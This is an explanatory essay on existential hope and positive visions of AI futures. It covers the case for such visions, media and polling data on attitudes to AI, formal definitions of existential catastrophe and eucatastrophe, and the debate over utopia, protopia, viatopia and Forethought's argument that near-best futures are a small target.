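# Existential Hope: The Effort to Picture Desirable Futures with AI

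## The case for picturing good AI futures

Existential hope, in everyday use, is the belief that people can build a future in which humanity flourishes. Since about 2018, a small group of nonprofits, philosophers and novelists has tried to make that belief concrete by writing positive visions of artificial intelligence, which describe futures with AI that the writers think are both desirable and possible. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that has supported work on new technologies since 1986, runs the program that leads the effort, also called Existential Hope. AI companies and their investors also write optimistic accounts of the future.

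Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Steam engines and the machines they drove took over part of manual labor and did it more cheaply and with more power. Transformative AI would do the same to mental labor. Mental labor includes science, so such AI could speed up the invention of other technologies, including better AI. It also includes making decisions, so people who leave decisions to AI also give up some of their power.

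Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is). Human extinction would be one such catastrophe, and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be another. In 2023, many leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Existential hope, in its technical sense, is the positive counterpart of existential risk, the chance of an event that leaves the future worth far more than before.

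In *Positive visions for AI*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, L Rudolf L and Florence describe a good future with AI and argue for having such a vision. They start with chores, with AI systems handling tax returns and household robots washing the dishes. AI agents then help people and states coordinate. A job seeker's agent and an employer's agent search through every possible match and negotiate the details. Two states in a land dispute have their agents simulate the war, learn who would win, and strike a bargain without fighting. Later, everyone has expert advisers and a private tutor, AI drives research in every field, and medicine gets closer to eliminating the remaining causes of death. People who no longer need to work pursue art, sport and time with each other for their own sake.

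The vision is least well supported on whether people would live well without work. Rudolf and Florence offer the French bourgeoisie, the Victorian upper class, the Burning Man festival and rich startup founders around San Francisco as small samples of life after scarcity. Three of those groups lived, or live, on other people's labor, and the festival lasts a week. The examples give good reason to think that some people with money and time enjoy themselves, but they are weak evidence about a whole society. Rudolf and Florence concede that politics and conflict could spoil the result even if all the technology were available. They also devote a good part of the post to dangers, such as AI companions that displace friends and governments that use superhuman persuasion to end debate permanently.

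### Five premises

Put in order, the case for writing such visions runs as follows.

1. The long-run future could be far better than bare survival, and it will not become so by itself.
2. What a society pictures affects what it does.
3. The pictures of AI now in circulation are mostly dark or vague.
4. Pictures made on purpose can reach those who shape AI.
5. The gain from such pictures outweighs the harm they may do.

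The case for picturing good AI futures starts from the premise that avoiding catastrophe is not enough. If it were, "no catastrophe" would be all the picture a society needs. The staff of Existential Hope write that great outcomes are possible but not guaranteed. Rudolf and Florence give a reason why they are not guaranteed. Industrial states grew strong when they had a large, educated and prosperous middle class, so rulers had a motive to let one grow. They count this as luck. In an economy where AI does the mental work, a state might stay powerful without educated or prosperous citizens, and its rulers would lose that motive.

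Rudolf and Florence support the second premise, that pictures affect conduct, with an analogy and two stories about warnings that backfired. The analogy is to a nuclear power station, whose operators steer toward the narrow band of states in which the reaction neither dies out nor explodes. To do that they have to know where the band lies, not whether uranium is good or bad. In the first story, Oedipus's father brings about a prophecy by trying to escape it. The second is Sam Altman's statement that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known predictor of AI doom, got him interested in AI; Altman now heads OpenAI. A myth and an anecdote are not much evidence. The anecdote is also awkward for the argument, because it shows that a picture of the future can move an important person in a direction its author would have hated, and a hopeful picture could do the same.

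The fourth premise, about reach, applies to both people and AI systems. Existential Hope runs a podcast, events and a newsletter for people who are deciding what to study or work on. In *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, Lehman and Ngo try to define "beneficial AI" clearly enough for developers to aim at it. AI models also learn from what people write about AI, and Rudolf and Florence suggest that models draw on that text to predict how they should act. If so, a hopeful story might influence an AI system directly, even if no engineer reads it.

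Picturing good AI futures could do harm if it leads readers to relax when they ought to worry, or if people who want fewer restraints on AI use it as publicity. Rudolf and Florence saw the second danger in 2024, when they wrote that effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology developed as fast as possible, had taken the lead in AI optimism. They agree with its members that growth and innovation matter a great deal, but fault them for treating the benefits of innovation as a law of nature.

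The case depends on some premises more than others. It fails if pictures of the future do not affect what people do, or cannot reach anyone who matters. If the pictures already in circulation are more hopeful than its supporters believe, the case is weaker but still holds, because another hopeful picture adds less when there are already many.

### Which pictures of AI dominate

Rudolf and Florence make the clearest case that hopeful pictures have become scarce, arguing that visions of AI's benefits shrank as AI drew nearer. Early on, the mathematician I. J. Good called AI the last invention humanity would ever need to make, and the people who started the AI safety movement discussed on a mailing list how to colonize the universe. By 2024, in their account, some safety researchers thought extinction so likely that they worked on nothing else, people in policy avoided talk of distant benefits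 for fear of looking weird, and recent progress had drawn others into concrete machine-learning research. Commercial pressure had also made DeepMind and OpenAI less ambitious. Rudolf and Florence are describing a small community they are close to, and they offer no counts to support their account. The trend they describe among company leaders also soon reversed, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long essay on the benefits of powerful AI three months later.

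Most news coverage of AI appears to be neutral or positive, even in North America, where negative articles are more common. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) had two language models read 8,924 articles about AI that twelve English-language news organizations published between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimated a 33.1% chance that a North American article was negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% for outlets in China, India and the Middle East. North American reporters wrote more about risk, greed and bias, and less about progress and cooperation.

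Piper and Pearman attribute much of the regional gap to the habits of the North American press. When they controlled for the tone of the articles, North America's lead in cautionary lessons fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. In a comparison set of articles that were not mainly about AI, the North American chance of a negative rating was even higher, at 40.8%. That figure is less reliable than it looks because, according to their published prompts, they asked the models how each article represented AI, which is an odd question about an article on another subject.

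More recent coverage has become more negative, though positive stories still outnumber negative ones. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report for the media-monitoring company CARMA, rated 47% of coverage positive and 28% negative in the first half of 2026, based on 6,006 articles from 45 markets. The figures for 2025 were 57% and 13%, but that year's sample covered only 37 markets, which may explain some of the change.

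Popular stories about the future with AI are better described as vague than as dark. The optimistic ones are mostly about business. Sanchis lists AI as a "productivity miracle" first among the leading narratives of 2026. Middle East AI News reports in *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* that, in the 2025 data, coverage of companies' use of AI concentrated on efficiency and had much less about long-term change in healthcare, education or science. Researchers who read *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from 2020 to 2023 found a recurring idea that AI is coming and nobody can say where it leads, which the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes as "open-ended technological inevitability". Regular news readers will learn that AI makes offices more productive, but very little about how a school or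 a parliament might work in 2045.

Films portray AI as villainous about half the time, a share that has held steady for seventy years, according to *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* from the data newsletter Stat Significant. Its author used a model to sort more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia. The result contradicts the usual belief, reflected in the title of DW's *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025). But the count is only of characters, and a film can have a likable robot without showing a society worth living in. The hero of *WALL-E*, one of the newsletter's examples of friendly AI, lives on an Earth that people have buried in garbage and abandoned.

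American opinion of AI is much more negative than either the news or the films. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 40% expected AI to affect society badly over the next 20 years, 16% expected it to do good, and 31% expected equal amounts of each. In late September, the polling center AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults, of whom 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that majorities in both parties chose "too fast", with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans doing so.

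Another Pew survey, from June 2026, adds the trend. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life stands at these levels:

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
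| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became famous. After that, concern kept rising only among adults under 30, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. People worry about jobs in particular, and 71% of all adults expect AI to leave the country with fewer of them.

These polls measure worry, which may have causes other than a shortage of hopeful pictures. The pollsters did not ask anyone to describe a good future with AI. People may well have heard hopeful accounts and disbelieved the people giving them. Sanchis, who also reports a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries, found that chief executives supply almost half of the commentary on AI in the news, and the most positive part of it, but are among the sources the public trusts least. Academics are more critical and are the most trusted.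 If people worry partly because they distrust the sources of optimism, more optimism from the same sources will not remove that worry.

In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, a September 2026 essay for *Prospect* magazine, Mudd argues that it is disaster that people fail to picture. Nuclear war brings mushroom clouds to mind, but "loss of control over superintelligence" is an abstraction, and the philosopher Günther Anders observed after Hiroshima that human beings can build things whose effects they cannot imagine. The utopian visions, by contrast, are detailed. Altman has talked of uploading his brain to the cloud, Elon Musk wants humanity to live on several planets, and the investor Marc Andreessen has written of becoming "technological supermen".

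Mudd's examples are enough to refute the third premise as stated. Positive pictures of AI are common in the business pages and in the writings of the people who build and finance the technology. The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that few of the pictures that reach the public both come from someone with nothing to sell and describe institutions and ordinary life in any detail. Support for this claim is indirect, because the news studies measured tone and theme and did not look for detailed descriptions of societies. If the claim is right, writers of positive visions need to offer more than a cheerful tone and a list of cured diseases, which the companies already provide.

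## Existential hope and eucatastrophe as the counterparts of existential risk

In its technical sense, existential hope is the chance of what philosophers call an existential eucatastrophe, a much higher bar than a list of cured diseases. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden upward turn that brings a fairy tale to its happy ending, adding the Greek prefix *eu-* ("good") to "catastrophe", the downward turn in a Greek tragedy. The word appears in his essay *On Fairy-Stories*, which grew out of a 1939 lecture and first came out in 1947. The Gibbons Institute's *Eucatastrophe* gives an example from Tolkien's fiction, the cry "The Eagles are coming!", when the losing side in a battle learns that help is near.

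Flieger explains in *On Fairy Stories*, a Tolkien Estate guide to Tolkien's essay, that a eucatastrophe has its full effect only if sorrow or ruin was likely. It also comes as a gift, which Tolkien calls a grace "never to be counted on to recur" in the passage that The Pastor's Workshop reprints as *Tolkien on Happy Endings*. The philosophers who borrowed the word kept the sudden change for the better, but they wanted people to work for it.

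### From extinction to expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) came to the idea of eucatastrophe, a turn for the good, while trying to define existential catastrophe. Their four-page report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, begins with extinction. On the simplest definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants.

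The extinction definition is easy to understand, but it gives an odd answer in one imaginary case. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It rules for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano makes farming fail for decades and everyone dies. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the worst of the damage came when the regime took power, because from then on something was bound to finish humanity off eventually.

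Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, has a broader definition that handles this case. Besides premature extinction, it covers the permanent and drastic destruction of intelligent life's potential for desirable development, so the takeover itself counts. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then modify the example to give humanity a slight chance of escape. If the takeover no longer counts, the definition leaves out something that people should avoid for the same reasons as any other existential catastrophe. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. The problem arises because the regime destroys most but not all of humanity's potential, while Bostrom's wording treats potential as either destroyed or intact.

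Expected value comes in degrees, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of it. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 0, and humanity was certain to stay free before the takeover. If the regime leaves a 5% chance of escape, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 5. If the regime later removes that chance, expected value falls from 5 to 0. Each event destroys all or nearly all of the remaining expected value, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that humanity would then have suffered two existential catastrophes.

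If people escape instead, expected value climbs from 5 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord coined the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that greatly raises expected value in this way. They called the chance of such an event "existential hope".

Their main example of a eucatastrophe is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the Earth's future. The rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may also qualify, to the extent that they were not inevitable. More generally, they count any success in passing a "great filter", the economist Robin Hanson's term for a step so unlikely that it could explain why humans see no other civilizations. A planet's prospects are poor before it passes the filter, because it will probably fail, and they improve once that obstacle is gone.

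"Value" in these definitions means whatever people care about and want in the world, and "expected" requires probabilities, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord take to be objective. Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that anyone who defines catastrophe by expected value must also say something about the future's current expected value, which is itself a hard question.

Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, also points out in *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)* that if there is no limit to how good the future could be, and enormous values are likely enough, its expected value may be infinite or undefined. It would then be impossible to say what counts as a large fraction of it. Sandberg suggests comparing the whole range of outcomes instead. By that test, an event makes the future worse if it lowers the chance of reaching some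 levels of value without raising the chance of reaching any others. The test shows whether a change is for the better or worse, but not how large it is, and the definitions of catastrophe and eucatastrophe both depend on size.

### Greaves's refinements

Most writers on existential risk still define it by lost potential, as Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Ord returned to that wording in *The Precipice* (2020). Among recent works on AI, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) follows Ord, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines existential AI risk by outcomes that permanently destroy or drastically curtail humanity's potential. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) returns to extinction as the primary meaning, arguing that people who debate AI risk keep confusing different harms. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have some sympathy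 with that view and recommend the plainer term "extinction risk" wherever it fits.

Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that humanity's "potential", properly understood, is just expected value. If it meant the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow would not damage it, because the best future would still be possible. If it meant how well things would go on average under the best possible policy, it would leave out many of the scenarios people fear, which are frightening because humanity would not follow that policy.

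How we define potential matters even more for hope than for risk. If potential is the best future still possible, it can fall but never rise, because a future that was impossible yesterday cannot become possible today. No event could then be a eucatastrophe. The concept of existential hope therefore requires defining potential as expected value, or something close to it.

Greaves herself defines an existential eucatastrophe as an event that greatly increases expected value, by an amount "comparable to or greater than" the expected value of humanity's future at the time. An event that doubled the value of humanity's prospects would clearly qualify. She sets the zero point at humanity's immediate, painless extinction, so the happiness of distant aliens who never meet us does not count. Her candidates include the industrial revolution in the past, and space settlement and "friendly" advanced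 AI in the future.

Greaves also explains why the definition should use expected value rather than the value that actually results. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road and, through a chain of unforeseeable accidents, this leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. If only results counted, helping the stranger would be an existential catastrophe. She finds this verdict a little strange, though not absurd. By the same reasoning, missing a train could be a eucatastrophe if it happened to lead to a far better future.

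Greaves distinguishes events that change the world from news that only changes people's expectations. In her example, a dictatorship takes over and uses AI to make its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else hopes to overthrow it until they learn that they can't. Their expectations for the future collapse that day, although the catastrophe happened at the takeover. Greaves therefore starts from the probabilities that the evidence supports and asks what an event would cause, leaving aside what it would only reveal. Likewise, if astronomers found that the great filter lay in humanity's past, people would have reason to expect a better future, but the eucatastrophe would have happened long ago.

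Greaves is less convinced by the practical conclusion that Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw. They describe two groups working on the long-term future. One tries to identify and prevent particular threats, which reduces existential risk. The other tries to prepare the world for whatever obstacles come, which they say increases existential hope. Greaves finds the link between preparation and eucatastrophe obscure. If the obstacles are further dangers, preparing for them is just an indirect way of reducing risk.

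Cotton-Barratt's own examples support her point, because they would do good at least partly by preventing something bad. In *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?* (2015), a forum post about the report, he proposes government that pays more attention to the long term, and adds that the benefit may come from lower existential risk afterward. He also proposes a shift in values so that people normally care about avoiding suffering, which may make vast future suffering much less likely.

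### When raising hope and reducing risk are the same act

Greaves uses a simple model to show how hope and risk are related. In it, a good outcome, S, is worth much more than its absence, not-S, which is worth much more than extinction. Suppose S is worth 100, not-S 10 and extinction 0. The future will be either S or not-S, and extinction only marks the zero point. If *p* is the chance of S, the expected value is 100*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 90*p*.

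| Chance of S | Expected value now | Change if S happens | Change if not-S happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | +45 | −45 |
| 95% | 95.5 | +4.5 | −85.5 |
| 5% | 14.5 | +85.5 | −4.5 |

When the chance of S is 50%, S would raise expected value by 82% and not-S would cut it by the same share, so S is a eucatastrophe and not-S is a catastrophe. Anything that makes S more likely both raises existential hope and reduces existential risk.

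When S is 95% likely, it is close to the status quo. Its arrival would add less than 5% to expected value, so it is not a eucatastrophe, while its loss would remove almost 90%. People who work to secure S are therefore only reducing existential risk. When S is 5% likely, its arrival would make expected value nearly seven times as large, whereas not-S would remove about 31%, which is less than most people would call a catastrophe. Work that raises existential hope without also reducing existential risk therefore aims at outcomes that are currently unlikely.

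These verdicts depend on how large a "large fraction" is. Greaves suggests that either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable threshold, and the verdicts above assume 50%. With a threshold of 90%, not-S could never be a catastrophe in this example. Even if S had been certain, the fall from 100 to 10 would remove exactly 90% of expected value, and her definition requires more than the threshold. Greaves also mentions the option of requiring a eucatastrophe to bring an increase of many times the existing value. If S had a 50% chance, its occurrence would fail that test, since it would not even double expected value. If a gain or loss of half is enough, raising hope and reducing risk are the same act whenever the chance of S is between about 11% and 63%.

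Carlsmith's point about premises matters in practice here because two people can agree on what S and not-S are worth and still disagree about whether not-S would be a catastrophe, if only one of them thinks S is likely. Someone who is already very pessimistic expects little value from the future, so they would see little loss in not-S.

But the value of the work does not depend on the label. Each percentage point added to the chance of S is worth 0.9, whether the chance starts at 5%, 50% or 95%. An optimist who calls a project reducing risk and a pessimist who calls it raising hope could both fund it. To choose between projects, they would need to know how much each one changes the odds and what it costs. Greaves leaves open whether there are any plausible eucatastrophes that people can do much to bring about.

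High starting odds are also a reason to doubt that most inventions would qualify as eucatastrophes. If an invention is nearly certain to come, its value is already part of the expected value of the future. A reader of Cotton-Barratt's forum post suggested whole brain emulation (running a human mind on a computer) and enough automation to give everyone a comfortable life. Cotton-Barratt replied that these might add enormous value in the medium term, but that their long-term effect was unclear because people would probably develop them at some point anyway.

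Greaves gives a second reason why existential hope and existential risk do not always correspond, based on what people call an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, but never founding one would not be, because there is no moment at which it happens. One could therefore call space settlement a eucatastrophe without calling its permanent absence a catastrophe. An event that made settlement far less likely, such as the collapse of industrial society, could still count as a catastrophe.

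Cotton-Barratt and Ord had made a similar point about planets where life might have arisen but did not. Bostrom's definition compares the future with the best that could have been, so every missed eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. They find it clearer to speak of a missed eucatastrophe than of a catastrophe that goes on for billions of years. This exception is mostly about words, because a planet without life lacks the same value under either name, and the reasons for wanting life to arise there are just as strong.

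### A probability and an attitude

Readers soon objected to the name "existential hope". The day after Cotton-Barratt's forum post in January 2015, one wrote that it sounded like the opposite of existential despair. Another said that "existential risk" had always reminded them of existentialism, and that they would have preferred "astronomical risks" and "astronomical benefits". Cotton-Barratt admitted he had not noticed the problem. He explained that English has no word for the chance of a good thing, and that earlier drafts had used only "existential eucatastrophe", which most people would take for something bad because it contains "catastrophe".

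The objectors were right about the confusion. Moore (2018) introduced the new website ExistentialHope.com for ClearerThinking.org and explained that the site took its name from the 2015 report. Yet the first resource page Moore described was called "Existential Angst & Existential Hope" and collected works by Nietzsche, Sartre and other philosophers concerned with meaninglessness. In Quartz's *"Existential Hope" is the website the world needs*, the site's founder, Allison Duettmann, called for a shift away from existential angst. Psychologists also link "existential" and "hope" in a sense unrelated to expected value. ISSEP's *Where There is Hope There is Meaning* describes hope as an "existential emotion" that helps people find meaning while they suffer.

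In its everyday sense, existential hope is an attitude combined with a commitment to act. The staff of Existential Hope, the program that took over the name, say they believe in a flourishing future and call for people to act "intentionally and ambitiously". The program's director calls hope "optimism with a plan" in a podcast episode on Audible. S. J. Beard's 2025 book, also titled *Existential Hope*, uses the phrase for a different attitude. According to Cherry (2025) in *Book review*, Beard's hope is not a form of optimism and grows out of courage, curiosity and compassion.

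Skoglund and elteerkers (2023), in *Existential Hope and Existential Risk*, acknowledge that the program uses the term much more broadly than Cotton-Barratt and Ord seem to have intended. This admission matters because elteerkers (a forum username) runs the program. They report that the program's website listed cryopreservation and safe fusion energy as possible eucatastrophes without specifying how much expected value an event must add. Neither is an obvious eucatastrophe under Cotton-Barratt's reasoning about inventions that people would make anyway.

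In the technical sense, existential hope is a probability, and it can be lower when people have more reason to feel hopeful. In the model above, people with a 95% chance of S have good reason to be cheerful, but S gives them no existential hope in this sense because its arrival would add too little to count as a eucatastrophe. People with a 5% chance of S have 5% existential hope, though they would be misjudging the odds if they felt confident that S would arrive.

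An argument that a eucatastrophe is possible therefore does not show that anyone should feel hopeful or do anything. Someone could accept the 5% and remain gloomy, or believe that nothing an ordinary person does will change it. People can also stay committed when the odds are poor. The philosopher Mara van der Lugt argues in *Hopeful Pessimism* that people facing climate change need hope without crude optimism. *Hope Without God?*, a review of the book in First Things, compares such pessimists to card players who expect to lose but do not always fold. Sandberg similarly separates hope from optimism, since a person can see overwhelming problems and still hope that something will get humanity through.

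Arguments for adopting a hopeful attitude are not evidence that a good future is likely. Sandberg cites research on hope as a personality trait, which combines believing that one can reach one's goals with being able to think of ways to do so. The trait predicts students' academic achievement even after controlling for intelligence, personality and earlier results. This is a good reason to encourage hope in students, but it does not show that civilization will flourish. Hopeful people might make a eucatastrophe more likely by doing more to bring it about, but establishing whether they do would take evidence from psychology and history, not just a definition of existential hope.

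## What counts as a desirable future

When Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined existential hope, they let "value" stand for whatever people care about. Anyone who writes a positive vision has to be more specific. The least demanding target is survival, which only requires saying what humanity should avoid. More demanding targets include utopia, which is an ideal end state, protopia, which is continual improvement, and viatopia, which is an intermediate state from which people could go on to something better.

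### A destination, a direction and a waypoint

Thomas More coined the word "utopia", from the Greek for "no place", for his 1516 book about an imaginary island. A utopian writer describes a finished society, including who owns what, who governs and how people spend their days. In *Looking Backward* (1888), Edward Bellamy described an America that had peacefully become equal by 2000. "Utopia" is now often an insult. Tveit (2026), in *Utopia is not a metaphor*, observes that the word suggests naivety, or a dystopia in disguise. Jonathan Esty, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Why utopias still matter*, blames the twentieth century, when industrial weapons killed on a huge scale and attempts to redesign society ended in totalitarianism.

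Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed protopia as a more modest aim. He describes it as slow improvement, "more a direction than a destination", and thinks we already live in it. The world can be 49% terrible and still make progress, provided people create about 1% more each year than they destroy. The difference is so small that people see it only in hindsight. A protopian writer therefore has to specify what gets better, but not where it ends. Kelly concedes in *Slouching towards Protopia* that even this is hard to picture, because every improvement brings new problems.

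The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that trying to improve the world without a goal gives too little guidance for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. In his essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research nonprofit Forethought, he complains that companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost nobody has described what should come after it. He suggests aiming for viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. Describing viatopia requires specifying the conditions that keep very good futures within reach. Examples in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* include preventing autocracy after the arrival of human-level AI, delaying decisions about who owns space, and making new institutions of world government explicitly temporary.

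A hard case makes the differences between these targets easiest to see. Imagine a society whose citizens are all rich, safe and content. Their economy runs on billions of digital workers, which are conscious programs that suffer. The programs' owners may copy, edit or delete them. The citizens sincerely believe the programs feel nothing, and they have written the owners' rights into a constitution that nobody can amend.

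| Target | What the writer specifies | Verdict on this society |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Outcomes to avoid | Acceptable, since humanity is safe |
| Utopia | The finished society | Depends on whether the writer noticed the error |
| Protopia | What should keep improving | Acceptable, if only the citizens count |
| Viatopia | Conditions that keep very good futures within reach | Unacceptable, since nobody can correct the error |

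Survival here means avoiding extinction. On the broader definition of existential catastrophe, the constitution itself might be one, if it destroyed enough expected value.

A utopian writer can easily make the same mistake as the citizens. Thomas More's Utopia, for example, has slaves. Protopia does little better, because the citizens could become 1% richer every year while the number of suffering workers grew even faster. Whether that is progress depends on who counts, and aiming for gradual improvement doesn't settle that question.

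Of the four, only viatopia rules out this society before anyone has identified the error, because an unamendable constitution is enough to disqualify it. But suppose the constitution had instead permanently banned the ownership of conscious beings. Keeping every option open would then mean keeping slavery possible, so supporters of viatopia need some moral views to decide which options deserve protection.

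### The argument that a near-best future is a small target

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that errors like this one could spoil most futures that look wonderful. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), one of Forethought's "Better Futures" essays, they value extinction at 0 and a "best feasible" future at 1. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A eutopia ("good place") has at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least 50%.

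Forethought calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying "Surviving", the chance of avoiding a future of almost no value this century, by "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if humanity survives. In its illustration, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, so the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would raise that by 2 percentage points, to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it by 72 points, to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Certain survival adds so little because, on these figures, the futures it saves are worth only a tenth of what they could be.

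Other figures give very different ratios. The first row below is Forethought's illustration, and the rest apply the same formula to other inputs.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 80% | 50% | 10 points | 40 points | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 16 points | 16 points | 1 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 points | 45 points | 9 |

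Most of the argument therefore concerns why Flourishing should be as low as 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse first point out that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, brutal punishment and the subjugation of women, and that often even the victims did not see these as wrong. They then describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people on an unspoiled Earth, with no war and hardly any animal suffering, and look for ways it could still fall far short.

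A society could fall far short of the best future available to it by staying too small. If each additional happy life adds the same value, a society confined to one solar system misses nearly everything that one spread over many galaxies could achieve, even though its members wouldn't feel the lack. A society could also misunderstand what makes a life go well. If only pleasant experience matters, an advanced civilization should build minds that feel constant bliss, but a universe full of such minds would be nearly worthless if knowledge and friendship matter too. Digital beings with no rights might be mistreated by their owners, but if they can vote and their numbers grow quickly, they will soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important. MacAskill and Moorhouse take no side on these questions, but argue that there is often no safe choice that most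 reasonable moral views would accept.

A simple model shows how one flaw could greatly reduce a future's value. Suppose that value is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor scores 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. The best feasible future, defined in the model as one at the 99.9th percentile, scores about 0.48. A future better than three quarters of the alternatives scores 0.034, about 7% of the best feasible value, and only about 1.5% of futures reach half of it.

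The second part of the case examines how many futures would count as mostly great under different moral theories. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a theory "fussy" if very few futures would qualify and "easygoing" if many would. Theories on which value grows in proportion to resources are fussy. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so under these theories an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

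Most theories that put an upper limit on value are also fussy, though they look more easygoing. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small a part of the total that value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the theory combines good and bad. If it adds up goods and bads separately and limits each total, using even one part in 10²² of all resources for something bad could keep a future from being mostly great. To be easygoing, a theory with an upper limit has to set a low limit on the difference humanity makes and weigh goods and bads together before applying it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such theories have serious problems.

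### Objections to the argument

The five-factor model is the weakest part. Its result depends on how many factors the modeler chooses: the average future has about a quarter of the best feasible value with two factors, but only about 2% with ten. The factors are also unlikely to be independent. A society wise enough to treat digital beings well would probably make better decisions about population and space too, which would make very good futures more common than in the model. The model also multiplies only positive numbers, so it leaves out futures worse than extinction. Including them would lower Flourishing and strengthen the case for improving the futures in which humanity survives, but would also make the ratio of 36 meaningless, because survival could then do harm.

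The essay's way of measuring value also implies that, if a happy, peaceful future has less than half the value of a eutopia, a 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction is better than having that happy future for certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and admit that their view is not intuitively obvious. Most people would surely refuse to bet everyone's life on those odds. They could defend the refusal by adopting an easygoing theory, despite its problems, or by rejecting the formal argument's assumption that any two futures can be compared on a single scale.

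MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate the size of the target on the assumption that nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best outcomes. They compare a near-best future to a small island, which is hard to reach by drifting but which a crew with good navigation may still find. A separate essay in the series covers whether humanity will navigate well, so the small target alone does not establish that Flourishing is 10%.

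Finally, the ratio of 36 compares two complete solutions, neither of which anyone can achieve. On Forethought's figures, one more percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as one more point of Surviving. Work on survival would still do more good if the same effort gained more than eight times as many points there. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill considers how neglected and tractable work on flourishing is, as well as its scale, and presents it as a complement to preventing catastrophe. The argument gives good reason to think that improving the futures in which we survive may matter as much as surviving, but much less reason to believe any particular ratio.

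### How good life could be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people underestimate the best futures because they imagine the present with its problems removed. He distinguishes concrete utopias, which describe life in familiar human terms, from sublime ones, which stress how far a good future would exceed our understanding. Concrete utopias tend to be too small, which he illustrates with Nick Bostrom's example of apes who are considering whether to evolve into humans and list more bananas among the advantages. Humans do have more bananas, but the apes miss nearly everything else that makes human life worth having. Sublime utopias avoid this mistake, but they can become so vague that nobody wants them.

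Carlsmith steers between the two by starting from the best moments in actual lives, which show that life can be at least that good. Those moments also come from a brain that uses about 20 watts and sends signals far more slowly than physics allows. Modest differences between brains separate a mouse's mental life from a person's, so brains that differ from ours by much more should allow experiences far better than anyone has had.

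Most of this is plausible, but the last step needs the extra premise that value rises with the range of possible minds. Carlsmith accepts that he could be wrong here if human values turn out to be too narrow for us to care about experiences very different from our own. Evidence about the best human experiences helps only a little. Forethought cites a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This suggests that a few experiences are far more intense than the rest, but it relies on memory, and an intense experience is not always a good one.

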